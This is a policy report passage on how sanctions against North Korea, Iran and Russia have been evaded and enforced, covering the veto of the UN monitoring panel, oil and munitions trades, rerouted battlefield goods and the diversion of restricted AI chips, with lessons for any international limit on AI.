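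In 2016 the UN Security Council told governments to expel anyone working for a North Korean bank. In early 2018 the UN Panel of Experts still counted more than 30 such representatives abroad, including in China and Russia. A representative can open accounts in the name of a local trading company, so that a payment for North Korea looks like ordinary business to the bank that handles it. A small country's regulator may well miss such a payment. But the Panel named many of the representatives, and a government needs little capacity to expel a named person, so by then those who remained were there mainly because governments were unwilling to expel them.

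UN sanctions gave governments until December 2019 to send home North Koreans earning money in their countries. Russia reported that the number with work permits fell from about 30,000 at the end of 2017 to about 11,500 a year later. China said it had sent back more than half of its North Korean workers but gave no figure. Both governments had evidently begun to comply, so it is hard to blame their later failures on a lack of capacity. Employers wanted cheap labour, and neither government was willing to cut it off completely.

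**Unanswered questions.** In 2018 the Panel described more than 40 previously unreported shipments from North Korea to Syria between 2012 and 2017, and it asked Syria about North Korean weapons technicians there. Syria replied that the only North Korean experts in the country were athletics and gymnastics coaches, and it didn't provide the documents the Panel had requested. Syria's government was a customer, so it had no reason to help. Other governments didn't reply, and the Panel could do little except publish the fact that they hadn't.

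### How the Council lost its monitors

Russia's attitude to the sanctions changed gradually at first. In September 2018, the United States accused it of pressing the Panel to remove evidence of Russian violations from a report. Russia and China proposed easing the sanctions in 2019 and again in 2021. In May 2022, after North Korea had resumed testing intercontinental missiles, they vetoed an American draft resolution that would have tightened the sanctions. But Russia still voted in March 2023 to extend the Panel's mandate for another year.

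In September 2023 North Korea began sending Russia ammunition for its war in Ukraine. The UN Panel of Experts, which monitored the sanctions, began investigating, and its March 2024 report described the voyages of the Russian ships involved. Later that month Russia vetoed the renewal of the Panel's mandate, while thirteen Security Council members voted in favour and China abstained. The mandate ended on 30 April, after almost 15 years.

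*Unlawful Military Cooperation including Arms Transfers between North Korea and Russia* (2025) argues that Russia ended the UN Panel of Experts to keep its own violations from scrutiny. The report is by the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, a group of eleven governments that took over the monitoring afterward. All eleven oppose Russia in the war in Ukraine, but the timing supports their claim. Russia said that the Panel had become a tool of the West and that the Security Council should review the sanctions every year instead of leaving them in force indefinitely. It had held similar views for years without ending the Panel, and the main change since it voted to renew the Panel in 2023 was that it had started buying North Korean weapons.

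The Russian government was itself North Korea's customer, and it needed shells that few other countries would sell it, so Russia was neither a typical black knight nor a typical commercial sanctions buster.

In April 2024, during the Panel's last weeks, three of its experts went to Ukraine to examine the remains of a missile that had hit Kharkiv. They identified it as a North Korean Hwasong-11. The day after the Panel's mandate expired, 50 states and the European Union criticised the veto in a statement and called for another source of independent analysis, according to Security Council Report's *August 2024 Monthly Forecast* (2024).

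The 1718 Committee still exists, though in a reduced state. By August 2026, Council members had not agreed on who should chair it that year, according to Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). The committee can still do routine work. For example, the UN amended one entry on its blacklist on 13 November 2026, according to a notice reproduced in Mr. Sanctions' *Security Council 1718 Sanctions Committee Updates One Entry on Its Sanctions List* (2026).

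### The team that replaced the Panel

The United States, South Korea, Japan and eight other countries founded the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team in October 2024. It investigates violations and publishes its findings, as the Panel did, but it has no mandate from the Council and no Chinese or Russian members. It relies heavily on information that its member governments choose to share.

The MSMT's first report, published in May 2025, covered the arms trade between North Korea and Russia. One member government estimated that in 2024 North Korea sent Russia up to 9 million artillery shells and rockets, in 49 shipments, and at least 100 ballistic missiles. North Korea also sent more than 11,000 troops late that year. The MSMT found that Russia supplied air defence equipment and electronic warfare systems in return, along with feedback on the missiles' performance that helped North Korea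 improve their guidance.

The ammunition figure is uncertain. In April 2025 the Open Source Centre, a British non-profit that works from public information, estimated that Russian ships had carried 4.2 to 5.8 million munitions since August 2023, a much lower number over a longer period. In March 2026 it published a new estimate of 8 to 11 million rounds since mid-2023, according to Security Council Report's *May 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). The estimates differ by millions of rounds, but all of them indicate a very large trade. The evidence for missiles and troops is firmer. Conflict Armament Research, another British organisation, found Korean lettering and distinctive North Korean parts in missile debris in Ukraine, and Russia and North Korea both admitted the troop deployment in April 2025.

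The team also compared governments' reports of oil deliveries with satellite evidence. Governments had told the 1718 Committee about deliveries of around 300,000 barrels in 2024, some 60 percent of the cap. Satellite images analysed by the Open Source Centre and the BBC showed North Korean tankers calling 43 times at a single Russian terminal between March and October. The analysts estimated that these ships took on more than a million barrels. If they are right, at least 700,000 barrels were missing from the UN's tally.

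Russia also helped with payments. According to one of the team's members, in November 2023 it set up ruble accounts at MRB Bank in South Ossetia, a breakaway region of Georgia, for two blacklisted North Korean banks.

#### Stolen cryptocurrency and hired programmers

The team's second report, from October 2025, covered online theft and North Korea's information technology (IT) workers. It estimated that North Korean hackers stole at least $2.8 billion in cryptocurrency between January 2024 and September 2025. More than half came from one attack on the exchange Bybit in February 2025. The Panel had attributed about $3 billion to 58 suspected attacks over the seven years to 2023, so the amount stolen each year appears to have risen several-fold.

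North Korea's hackers can steal cryptocurrency without another government's permission, but they need help to spend it. The team found that the hackers relied on brokers in China and a payment company in Cambodia to turn it into ordinary money. Better policing in those countries could make the thefts less profitable even if it didn't prevent them.

The IT workers depend more directly on foreign host countries. They use false or borrowed identities to get remote jobs with companies that would not knowingly hire a North Korean, and accomplices may keep an employer's laptop at an address in the country where the worker claims to live. North Korea has few good internet connections, so many of the workers live abroad. The team located them in at least eight countries, including China, Russia, Laos, Cambodia and Nigeria. Those in China and Russia can earn up to $10,000 a month.

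A host government could detect some of the North Korean programmers through visa and residence records. But a dozen programmers in a rented flat are much less conspicuous than a ship full of coal, and the companies they deceive are often on another continent. Some of the African and Asian hosts may not know who they are. Ignorance is a less convincing excuse for China and Russia, which closely control who lives in their territory and have been warned for years.

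#### Workers disguised as students

In MSMT's most recent report, *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), published on 16 September, the eleven governments estimate that between 35,600 and 101,280 North Koreans were working in at least 17 countries. About 20,000 to 70,000 of them were in China and 15,000 to 30,000 in Russia. The Panel's last report put the total at more than 100,000, in around 40 countries. The range of the new estimate is too wide to tell whether the number of workers has fallen since.

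North Korea's government takes 80 to 90 percent of its overseas workers' wages, and the team estimates that it earned $450 million to $800 million from them in 2025. The upper figure looks too high for ordinary labourers. The team estimates an average wage of $7,500 a year in Russia and says that pay in China is generally lower. Even at the Russian wage, 101,280 workers would earn only about $760 million before the government took its share. Highly paid IT workers may account for some of the difference.

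Russia actively helps North Korea evade the sanctions. According to MSMT, its government created a student visa scheme to disguise North Korean workers, some of whom build military drones at Alabuga in Tatarstan. China's behaviour is harder to interpret. Between 10,000 and 20,000 workers went home from 2023 to 2025, but about 10,000 new ones arrived between January 2025 and January 2026. The new arrivals may have been routine replacements for workers whose contracts had ended.

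The team warned 35 countries before publishing and offered to include any substantive response. That gives a government some chance to repair its reputation, as the Panel's letters did. Publicity also leads to penalties when the team's members act on it. In October 2026, the members welcomed new US, Australian and EU sanctions over North Korea's cyber activities and its workers abroad, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026).

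### The case against the sanctions and the team

China and Russia blame the United States and its allies for the tension on the Korean peninsula. They say that Washington has done too little to give North Korea a reason to negotiate, and they have argued for easing the sanctions because of the harm to ordinary people. In its later reports, the Panel accepted that the sanctions had unintentionally made life worse for civilians, although it couldn't separate their effect from that of North Korea's own policies. This harm is a good argument for more exemptions for food and medicine, but it does little to justify buying missiles from North Korea.

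North Korea rejects the sanctions entirely. In September 2026 it called the new Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) a US-backed "ghost group" and its work unlawful interference, according to Hou's *North Korea denounces MSMT as 'ghost group' over its overseas labor findings* (2026). Its foreign ministry also said it wouldn't tolerate efforts to curb the country's cooperation with others, according to Daily Maverick's *North Korea says new sanctions cannot block development, KCNA reports* (2026).

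Security Council Report notes that some Council members also seem to feel that the team lacks the authority of a body with a UN mandate. Their concern is reasonable when it comes to credibility, since a group of North Korea's adversaries is choosing which intelligence to publish. But the team doesn't claim to create obligations. Those come from the Council's resolutions, which are still in force and bind Russia.

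### What the sanctions achieved despite the leaks

North Korea's known trade is still far smaller than it was. China recorded imports of about 22 million tonnes of North Korean coal in 2016. The Panel reported 3.7 million tonnes for the first eight months of 2019, which would come to about 5.5 million over a full year, a quarter of the 2016 amount. US officials put North Korea's refined oil imports before the caps at around 4.5 million barrels a year, so even three times the present limit would be a third of that. A South Korean trade agency estimated that North Korea's recorded exports fell from $2.8 billion in 2016 to less than $250 million in 2018.

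Enforcement by many governments therefore made a large difference in those years, even though it was uneven. The effect is harder to trace after January 2020, when North Korea closed its borders because of Covid-19. AsiaOne's *North Korea's sanctioned coal trade rebounds as UN monitoring lapses* (2026) cites a Seoul-based rights group's finding that coal and mineral exports have recovered in the absence of UN oversight, through a shipping network that runs through China and Russia.

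North Korea also has income that customs officers can't inspect. Its thefts in 2024 and 2025 were worth about $1.6 billion a year. Adding the team's estimate for overseas labour brings the total to $2 billion or more a year, not far below North Korea's total exports in 2016. The comparison is rough, because launderers take a share of stolen money and exports cost money to produce. But it suggests that sanctions on goods can work as intended and still leave the government with almost as much to spend.

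The sanctions have failed in their main purpose. The head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked nuclear inspectorate, estimated in April 2026 that North Korea had "a few dozen" warheads. North Korea also launched about 150 ballistic missiles between 2019 and April 2025. Conflict Armament Research found recently made foreign components in a North Korean missile fired at Ukraine, so some parts are still getting past the embargo. North Korea might have built more weapons sooner without sanctions, but nobody can reliably measure how many more.

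### A limit on AI that depends on the Security Council

The Panel's mandate lasted only a year at a time, so Russia, like any permanent member, could end it by vetoing a renewal. Russia couldn't end the sanctions that way, because the resolutions have no expiry date and the United States, Britain or France could veto any attempt to repeal them. If the Council ever enforced a limit on AI, its inspectors would be much harder to remove with a mandate that continued until the Council voted to end it, because any permanent member could veto an attempt to do so.

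The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran reversed the veto in a similar way. Under its "snapback" procedure, UN sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. They returned in September 2025 despite opposition from Russia and China, which both refused to recognise the result. Careful drafting can therefore keep sanctions legally in force, but a permanent member's customs officers can still fail to apply them.

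The Committee acts only by consensus, so even while the Panel was working, China and Russia could stop it from acting on the Panel's findings about oil. An AI agreement could avoid this by setting the consequences of a finding in advance. For example, if inspectors reported that a barred developer had obtained more than a set number of chips, suppliers would have to stop selling to its host country without a further vote. Governments might be reluctant to give inspectors that much power, especially if the evidence was an estimate with as wide a range as those for North Korean oil.

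The Security Council would be least useful against the United States and China, the countries that matter most, because both are permanent members and could veto any limit on themselves. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from some votes on settling it peacefully, but not from votes on sanctions. The Council could realistically act only against AI projects in other countries, and only while no permanent member wanted to protect them.

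That condition can change quickly. Russia voted to renew the Panel in March 2023, and six months later it was receiving North Korean shells. A permanent member that had supported an AI limit might similarly later want something from a banned project, such as a model with military uses, and offer chips or hosting in exchange.

A shared fear of AI would help governments enforce limits on it, but China's record on North Korea suggests that fear may not be enough. China opposed North Korea's nuclear tests and voted for sanctions each time the UN Security Council imposed them. Yet it has enforced many of them loosely, and a common explanation is that it fears North Korea's collapse more than its weapons. A government could tolerate a foreign AI project it considers dangerous for similar reasons.

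If a veto ended official monitoring, a coalition could take over, as the eleven governments have done. They have been able to do much of this work from outside because tankers, cargo ships and missile debris are visible. Satellite images can also show large data centres, but not who is using the chips inside or what they are training. Monitors of an AI limit would need access to buildings and customer records, which a hostile host government could refuse without casting a veto.

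## How middlemen keep Iran and Russia trading

Iran and Russia have far larger economies than North Korea. Most of the sanctions on them come from the United States and its allies rather than the UN, so Turkish exporters and Chinese refineries can usually trade with them legally. Iran relies on such firms mainly to sell its oil, and Russia relies on them for Western electronics it needs for its weapons.

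### Iranian oil on its way to China

When the United States left the nuclear deal with Iran in 2018, it threatened secondary sanctions on anyone who bought Iranian oil. Japan, South Korea and India had stopped by mid-2019, but Chinese refineries kept buying. For several years China has taken about 90 percent of Iran's oil exports, about 1.4 million barrels a day in 2025, according to Gornall's *Is China learning to live without Iranian oil?* (2026).

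Iran's oil usually travels on old tankers. A shell company buys a ship that a mainstream owner would soon scrap, and changes the ship's name or flag if it attracts attention. The crew hides the tanker's position and pumps its cargo into another ship off Malaysia, a method also used in North Korea's oil trade. New papers then give the oil's origin as Malaysia. In 2024 China's customs service recorded about 1.4 million barrels a day of crude from Malaysia, more than twice what Malaysia produces, and none from Iran.

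This route was still busy in July 2026. The advocacy group United Against Nuclear Iran (UANI) counted 52 tankers that had left with Iranian cargoes since mid-June, 15 of which had reached the Singapore Strait on their way to an anchorage off Johor, in southern Malaysia (AsiaOne, *Iran oil stuck at sea surges as China's teapots turn to rival*, 2026).

Most of the buyers of Iranian oil are small independent refineries, known to traders as teapots, in China's Shandong province. China's state-owned refiners have largely avoided buying directly from Iran since 2018 because they borrow and trade in dollars. The teapots sell their fuel inside China and can do without American banks. The US Treasury began blacklisting individual teapots in March 2025, but the others kept buying.

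Buyers of Iranian oil want a discount for the risk. Traders said Iranian Light, a common export grade, sold for about $3 a barrel less than the Brent benchmark in March 2025. The discount was more than $8 that autumn, after Washington had blacklisted a large Chinese import terminal and many teapots, China's small independent refiners, had run short of import quotas. At 2025 volumes, each dollar of discount cost Iran about $510 million a year. Even an $8 discount would have cost it about $4 billion a year, roughly 12 percent of the oil's value at the market price. Iran also had to pay for the tankers, the transfers and the middlemen.

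Iran finds it harder to bring its oil revenue home than to find buyers. China's independent "teapot" refineries mostly pay in yuan through small Chinese banks, which do too little American business for US sanctions to threaten them much, and Iran can spend yuan most easily on Chinese goods. In October 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that some of the oil, worth up to $8.4 billion in 2024, paid for Chinese construction projects in Iran, so Iran did not have to bring that part of the income home.

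Iran may also use digital currency. According to Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026), the United States sanctioned two companies, BitBank and Pishtaz Simorgh Electronic Trade, on 17 September 2026. The sanctions were part of a campaign against networks that the US says give sanctioned Iranians access to the international financial system. It is unclear how much oil money, if any, passes through the two companies.

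### What changed with the blockade

By February 2026, nearly eight years of US sanctions had made Iran's oil trade less profitable but had not stopped it. Iran exported almost 2.2 million barrels a day that month, by UANI's estimate. The United States, by then at war with Iran, blockaded Iranian ports in April. Exports picked up during an interim peace deal in June, but the deal broke down and the blockade resumed on 13 July.

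| Period | Million barrels a day | What the estimate covers |
|---|---:|---|
| 2025 | 1.4 | Exports to China |
| February 2026 | 2.2 | All exports |
| March 2026 | 1.1 | All exports |
| 15 June to 6 July 2026 | 1.35 | Oil loaded in Iran |
| Early July 2026 | 0.56 | Arrivals in China |
| September 2026 | About 0.5 | Exports to China |

These estimates come from several ship trackers and cover different stages of the journey, so they are only roughly comparable. The figure for early July is low partly because tankers take weeks to reach China.

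It also reflects competition. Once the Strait of Hormuz reopened in late June, other Gulf producers rushed to offer Chinese buyers oil at $5 to $8 below Brent. Iran's sellers held out for a discount of only $2 to $3. "Ironically Iranian oil becomes the most expensive," one trader told Reuters. Within a few weeks the teapots had bought at least 16 million barrels from Iraq, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates.

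The teapots bought whatever crude was cheapest, as expected of commercial sanctions busters. They did so again in October, when Gornall described them replacing Iranian crude with Iraqi crude out of self-interest. A state imposing sanctions can therefore sometimes draw such firms away from its target if someone else offers them a better deal.

The blockade soon made Iranian oil scarce. In August, sellers offered fewer cargoes for September and October delivery, and prices jumped, according to Liu and Chen's *Iranian oil offers to Chinese buyers fall as US blockade bites* (2026).

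Brooks (2026), *The US Blockade of Iran Holds*, rejects the rumours that circulated again in November that Iran was slipping large amounts of oil past the blockade. China's total crude imports were about two million barrels a day below their pre-war level, as much as Iran used to export. The match isn't conclusive, since the war also disrupted other Gulf exporters, but it is consistent with the steep fall that ship trackers had recorded by September. But a blockade is an act of war, and few governments would use one to enforce a trade rule.

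### The disputed return of UN sanctions on Iran

UN sanctions bind China, unlike American ones. On 27 September 2025 the UN's old sanctions on Iran came back into force after France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered the snapback procedure in the 2015 nuclear deal. The sanctions freeze Iranian assets abroad, halt arms deals and penalise work on ballistic missiles. They contain no general ban on buying Iranian oil, so China could accept them and still let its teapot refineries buy it.

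China and Russia don't accept the restored UN sanctions on Iran. In 2025 they argued that the three European governments had broken the nuclear deal and skipped its procedure for settling disputes. Russia now adds that Resolution 2231, which contained the snapback procedure, expired on 18 October 2025, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). This argument works only if the first one does, because under the resolution the old sanctions would lapse on that date only if they had not already returned.

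The snapback also revived a sanctions committee and authorised a panel of experts to monitor violations. The Secretary-General proposed members, but the Security Council never approved them. On 9 September 2026 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency voted to refer Iran to the Council. The next day, Russia and China opposed a push to reactivate the committee, according to Massoud's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026).

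A week later they vetoed an American proposal to extend the panel's mandate by a year, although 11 of the Council's 15 members supported it. The mandate was due to expire on 26 September, before the panel had done any work. France said it would study other ways to enforce the sanctions. The Associated Press mentions the possibility of a monitoring team of willing governments, like the one for North Korea.

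The sanctions remain in force, but the snapback procedure protected only the rules from a veto, not the inspectors.

### Western electronics on their way to Russia

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, a coalition led by the EU, the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan restricted exports of goods that Russia needs for its weapons. The coalition's Common High Priority list ranks 50 types of goods, from processors to machine tools, which analysts often call battlefield goods.

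Russia stopped publishing detailed trade figures, so researchers at the KSE Institute in Kyiv add up what its trading partners report selling to it. The first edition of their *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026) found that the value of Russia's imports of battlefield goods fell by more than half for an extended period. Direct exports from the coalition almost disappeared, and China's share rose from somewhat over a quarter before the war to around three quarters.

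Chinese factories could make many of the missing goods themselves. By 2025 they supplied 95 percent of Russia's recorded imports of static converters, which change electric current from one form to another. Russia had previously bought these from both China and Europe. Processors were harder to replace. Hong Kong, a centre for reselling chips, took over from Western suppliers, so Russia may still be getting mostly Western products this way. For bearings and optical parts, Russia turned largely to Malaysia, Kazakhstan and Thailand.

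The institute's totals are probably too low. Sellers and their governments have reason to hide exports to Russia. The UAE, which supplied about 5 percent of these goods in 2023 by an earlier KSE estimate, reports no detailed figures. Using individual Russian customs records, the institute found in a January 2024 study that imports of battlefield goods in the first ten months of 2023 were only about 10 percent below their pre-sanctions level.

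#### Goods that never arrived in Central Asia

Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan belong to a customs union with Russia, so goods pass between them with few checks. Russia is also a natural overland route from Europe to these countries. *Lost in transit* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2024) estimates how much of Europe's lost trade with Russia was rerouted this way, using monthly exports of thousands of products between 2017 and 2023.

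They combined three comparisons: before and after the sanctions, sanctioned and other goods, and exports to the three countries and to the rest of the world. Suppose Europe's exports of sanctioned goods to Kyrgyzstan triple while its exports of other goods there double. Exports of sanctioned goods have then risen by a factor of 1.5 relative to other goods, which a general boom in Kyrgyzstan can't explain. But if Europe's exports of the same goods to the rest of the world have also risen by a factor of 1.2 relative to other goods, part of the difference is due to higher demand everywhere. Dividing 1.5 by 1.2 leaves 1.25, or 25 percent unexplained growth.

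In the real data, the extra growth was around 25 to 45 percent, depending on the type of sanctioned good. There was no extra growth before the invasion. It appeared within weeks of the sanctions, and the new supply routes took about two to four months to set up.

The increase in exports to the three countries equaled only about 10 percent of the fall in direct exports to Russia, but the share varied widely by product. For more than 450 products, the increase was over half of the lost trade, and for laptops it was larger than the entire loss.

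Roughly half of the extra exports never appeared in the three countries' import records. In one customs category of brake and other vehicle parts, for example, Armenia and Kyrgyzstan recorded only 30 percent of what European exporters reported sending them in 2022. The two figures had roughly matched in earlier years. The most likely explanation is that the goods stayed in Russia, which saved the cost of hauling them to Central Asia and back.

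The EU responded in February 2023 by banning the transit of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, through Russia. Fewer of these goods then went missing than the trend for other goods would suggest, so the ban seems to have helped. But smugglers can use longer routes, as Bjørtvedt (2025), of the risk consultancy Corisk, found after Western governments closed a gap in the rules for Belarus. Sales of some battlefield goods from Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan to Russia rose again in 2025, according to a report described in bne IntelliNews' *New report documents how Central Asian states abet Russian sanctions busting*.

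### How much of the lost trade Russia replaced

The 10 percent figure covers only European and British goods that went through three countries. Russia replaced much more of its lost trade by buying similar goods from other suppliers, especially in China, but researchers disagree about how much it replaced this way.

In *Working Around Sanctions* (2025), Emlinger and Lefebvre compared the volume of Russia's imports of each product in 2021 and 2023. They found that other suppliers had fully replaced the lost imports of 37 percent of sanctioned products and 73 percent of products on the priority list. Each product counts equally, so a full replacement of cheap connectors can offset a severe shortage of processors in these percentages.

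Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues (2025), in *Trade sanctions*, used Russian customs records to measure the value of imports. When a country banned the export of a product to Russia, Russian imports of that product from that country fell by 55 percent. Total imports of sanctioned products, including rerouted goods and substitutes from other countries, were still down by 27 percent through 2023.

Different product lists and methods do not explain all of the disagreement. Emlinger and Lefebvre also report that the total value of Russia's imports of targeted products rose, which is hard to reconcile with a 27 percent fall. Simola's *The Effects of Economic Sanctions on Russia* (2026) reviews the research and concludes that Russia has not fully replaced most of the lost products. It also compares records from both sides of the border for five products, including processors and transistors, and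 finds that the value of trade fell in both sets.

A substantial shortfall across all sanctioned goods therefore seems likely. Estimates for battlefield goods alone vary much more, from about 10 percent in 2023 customs records to more than half in trading partners' figures.

### What Russia pays

Sanctions also raised the price of the goods that got through. Korhonen and Simola (2025), in *From sanctions to price surges*, found that sanctioned goods became more expensive for Russia even when they came from countries that had not imposed sanctions. Between 2021 and 2024, the price of controlled Chinese goods rose by 87 percent for Russian buyers, while the price of similar goods sent elsewhere rose by 9 percent, according to The Moscow Times' *China Hikes Prices on Dual-Use Goods Exports to Russia* (2025).

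Higher spending can hide a smaller supply. Russia spent 76 percent more on Chinese ball bearings in 2024 than in 2021 but received 13 percent fewer, according to Ukrinform's *China raises prices on military-related exports to Russia due to sanctions*. The price therefore roughly doubled.

The second edition of KSE's *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026) reports the largest markup. It estimates that in 2025 Russia paid China about four times what China's other customers paid for battlefield goods, a premium of about 300 percent.

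| Goods sold to Russia | Compared with | Extra price |
|---|---|---:|
| Sanctioned goods from Turkey (Ukrinform) | Other Turkish exports | 25–55% |
| Goods from Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan (Chupilkin and colleagues) | Earlier prices | About 70% |
| Priority-list goods from all suppliers (Emlinger and Lefebvre) | Prices before the war and in other markets | 122% |
| Battlefield goods from China, 2025 (Risinger and Hilgenstock) | What China's other customers pay | About 300% |
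| Battlefield goods from all suppliers (Risinger and Hilgenstock) | World market price | Under 50% for most of the war |

The figures differ partly because they measure different things. For instance, Russia already paid China a premium in 2021, so the sanctions can't account for all of the 300 percent. The figure in the last row is much lower because Russia gets some high-volume goods, such as wireless equipment, at a discount from suppliers outside China.

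All of these studies also calculate prices by dividing the value of a shipment by the number of items or their weight. If Russia used to buy simple machine tools from China and now buys advanced ones there that it once got from Germany, the average price of Chinese tools rises even if no seller has raised a price. The estimates are therefore weaker evidence of the exact markup than of the fact that Russia pays considerably more.

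Some of the extra money goes on transport and insurance, the cost of which rose by 53 percent for priority-list goods from countries without sanctions. But Emlinger and Lefebvre attribute most of the overall price increase to exporters' profit margins, which is the premium that Early's theory predicts. That premium doesn't include the loss of quality from switching suppliers. Before the war, Western goods were on average 78 percent more expensive than goods of the same type from countries that later stayed out of the sanctions, which suggests that the Western goods were better. According to Simola, Russian companies have since said in surveys that the substitutes, particularly Chinese ones, are often of lower quality.

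### Profit and politics in the same trade

*A game of cat and mouse* (2025), by the Polish research institute OSW, suggests that Iran, North Korea and China may be helping Russia for ideological reasons, while countries such as Turkey do it for profit.

China's exporters look like commercial sanctions busters, since a company that charges Russia four times the usual price is trading for profit. Their government also has political reasons to let them trade. It regards the United States as a rival, rejects sanctions that the UN has not approved, and would lose a partner if Russia were badly weakened. It can support Russia's war effort without spending anything, because Russia pays for the goods.

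The Iranian oil trade combines motives in much the same way. The owners of the old tankers and the teapot refineries work for money, and Malaysia tolerated the transfers off its coast until recently. China and Russia provide political protection at the UN. Russia is also repaying a favour, since Iran supplied it with attack drones early in the war in Ukraine.

Governments of smaller countries may have too much to lose by scrutinizing this trade. Chupilkin and colleagues estimate that the additional trade Western economies sent through Armenia and Kyrgyzstan in 2022 was equivalent to 8 to 11 percent of those countries' GDP. Most of that was the value of the goods rather than local income, but the traffic still brought business to hauliers, warehouses and banks.

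Turkey and the UAE also fit Golub's finding that US allies trade more than expected with countries under US sanctions. Because their traders work for profit, a credible threat to that profit should change their behaviour. China's government is less likely to give in to such a threat, though individual Chinese companies and banks might.

### Pressure on the banks

In December 2023, President Biden authorised secondary sanctions on foreign banks that handle payments for Russia's military industry. A bank could now lose its access to dollars over a payment that earned it a small fee. Many banks in Turkey, the UAE and China began to delay or refuse payments from Russia, including payments for ordinary goods.

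Trade fell quickly. Turkey's exports to Russia were about a third lower in February 2024 than a year earlier, and about a fifth lower over the whole of 2024. China's exports to Russia were about 16 percent lower in March 2024 than in March 2023, but they were growing again in the second half of the year and ended it about 4 percent up. The effect in the UAE is impossible to measure because the country lacks detailed statistics.

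Much of the business in China stayed there, as importers turned to small regional banks with no American business, payment agents who charged a commission of several percent, and barter. Any effect the bank sanctions had on total trade was short-lived. China's trade with Russia shrank in 2025, but its exports to Russia and imports from it both grew by over 20 percent in the first half of 2026, according to BOFIT's *China-Russia bilateral goods trade increased rapidly in the first half* (2026).

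Total trade is a poor guide to trade in battlefield goods, and India is the clearest case. In an average month of 2023, Russia bought between $1 million and $10 million of electronic components and similar goods from India. In August 2024 it bought $137 million worth, more than from any country except China. The US deputy Treasury secretary had reportedly warned India's banking association against such business in a July letter, and in September the trade fell about 95 percent, to $7 million. Risinger and colleagues see the drop mainly as proof that secondary sanctions are powerful, though they allow that Russia and India were also trying to balance their trade.

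Malaysia's exports of bearings and other mechanical parts peaked in the same month, at $20 million, and fell to under $1 million a month for most of 2025. Thailand's exports of battlefield goods then reached a record $32 million in February 2025. Some of Malaysia's business may have moved to Thailand, but nobody has traced goods from one country to the other. Thailand's total is also far too small to replace what India had sold.

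Chinese sellers did not immediately raise their premium after the US order, as they might have if the banks had made their goods much scarcer. But customs prices exclude the commissions that Russian buyers paid to get their payments through, so the buyers' total cost may have risen without appearing in the data.

Banks also seem to matter, though the evidence is indirect. Exporters of some products usually insist on a letter of credit, which is a bank's promise to pay once the seller presents the right documents. The banks at both ends have to check who the customer is. Chupilkin and colleagues found considerably less rerouting through Armenia and Central Asia in products that depend on these letters.

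### Failure or a costly success?

People who think the export controls failed can cite the Western components that Ukrainian authorities still regularly find in Russian weapons. Russia has even increased its imports of computer-controlled machine tools, though of no other category of battlefield goods, by paying a Chinese premium of nearly 300 percent.

Such premiums hardly matter to a missile maker. If a missile costs $1 million and contains $5,000 worth of imported chips, quadrupling the price of the chips raises the missile's cost by 1.5 percent. Missile makers need so few chips that smugglers can supply a whole production run in a handful of shipments, and a delay of two to four months is only a nuisance to a government with a stockpile. Russia appears to have built one. Its imports of the most sensitive chips from the Netherlands tripled to $63 million in December 2021, two months before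 the invasion.

The controls look more successful if they were meant to weaken Russian industry as a whole. Egorov and colleagues found that companies that had relied on sanctioned imports produced 14 percent less through 2023, and that competitors did not make up the difference. Companies in the military supply chain suffered similar losses, despite the government's heavy spending on the war. The comparison with less exposed companies helps separate the effects of sanctions from the general effects of the war, but not from the effects of many Western firms choosing to leave Russia.

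Until the blockade, US sanctions reduced Iran's oil income, but Iran still sold more than a million barrels a day. The sanctions failed if the aim was to end the trade, as the first Trump administration said it was in 2019, but they were a modest success if the aim was to leave Iran with less to spend.

Neither case shows sanctions imposing costs high enough to make the target give in. Simola considers the sanctions on Russia effective in raising its costs but accepts that those costs have not been high enough to stop the war.

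An AI project is more like Russia's industry than Russia's missile makers, because it needs chips in bulk and a 27 percent shortfall would hurt it. Replacements might also be harder to get. Russia made up for most of its losses with goods that Chinese factories could produce, and relatively little with European goods rerouted through its neighbours. A buyer cut off from advanced AI chips would have to rely much more on rerouting.

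## How restricted AI chips reach barred buyers through other countries

Chinese AI developers have relied heavily on American chips, which explains the demand for restricted ones. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a study by the Center for a New American Security, looked at 22 notable Chinese models whose training hardware was publicly known. Developers had trained only two of them on Chinese chips. This figure doesn't measure smuggling, because the other models may have been trained on chips that were legal to buy at the time or that were located in other countries.

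The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Since then, many chips have reached China through diversion, the sending of goods to a destination or user other than the declared one. In *Diversion and resale* (2026), the research institute Epoch AI estimates that diverted chips equivalent to about 660,000 H100s had reached China by the end of 2025, making up roughly a third of the country's compute. The estimate is very uncertain, and almost 90 percent of the documented computing power behind it comes from two cases that are still unresolved.

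### From server maker to final user

Diversion usually begins with an ordinary sale. Nvidia sells chips to companies such as Supermicro and Dell, which build them into servers and sell the servers directly or through distributors. A company in a third country buys the servers and names itself or another permitted company as the user. A broker then arranges transport to China, where a reseller or the final user takes delivery.

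Until November 2026, most sales to Southeast Asia's main data centre markets needed no American licence. The 2023 rules required one for shipments to China and more than 40 other countries, and for sales anywhere to companies with headquarters in China. They did not cover sales to a Singaporean company buying for a data centre in Malaysia. No official reviewed such a sale in advance, so the seller had to judge the customer for itself. The rule of 16 November adds licensing requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Department sees a higher than normal risk of diversion, according to Tang.

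Nvidia knows which server makers it supplies and often learns who will use a large order. It also earns the most from each server, because it keeps over 70 percent of its revenue after production costs. American law forbids it to sell when it knows the goods will go to a barred user. Knowing includes being aware that this is highly probable, and prosecutors can infer that awareness if a company deliberately ignored the signs. Nvidia therefore has to screen its customers and look into anything suspicious, but no general rule has required it to keep checking where its chips are after the sale.

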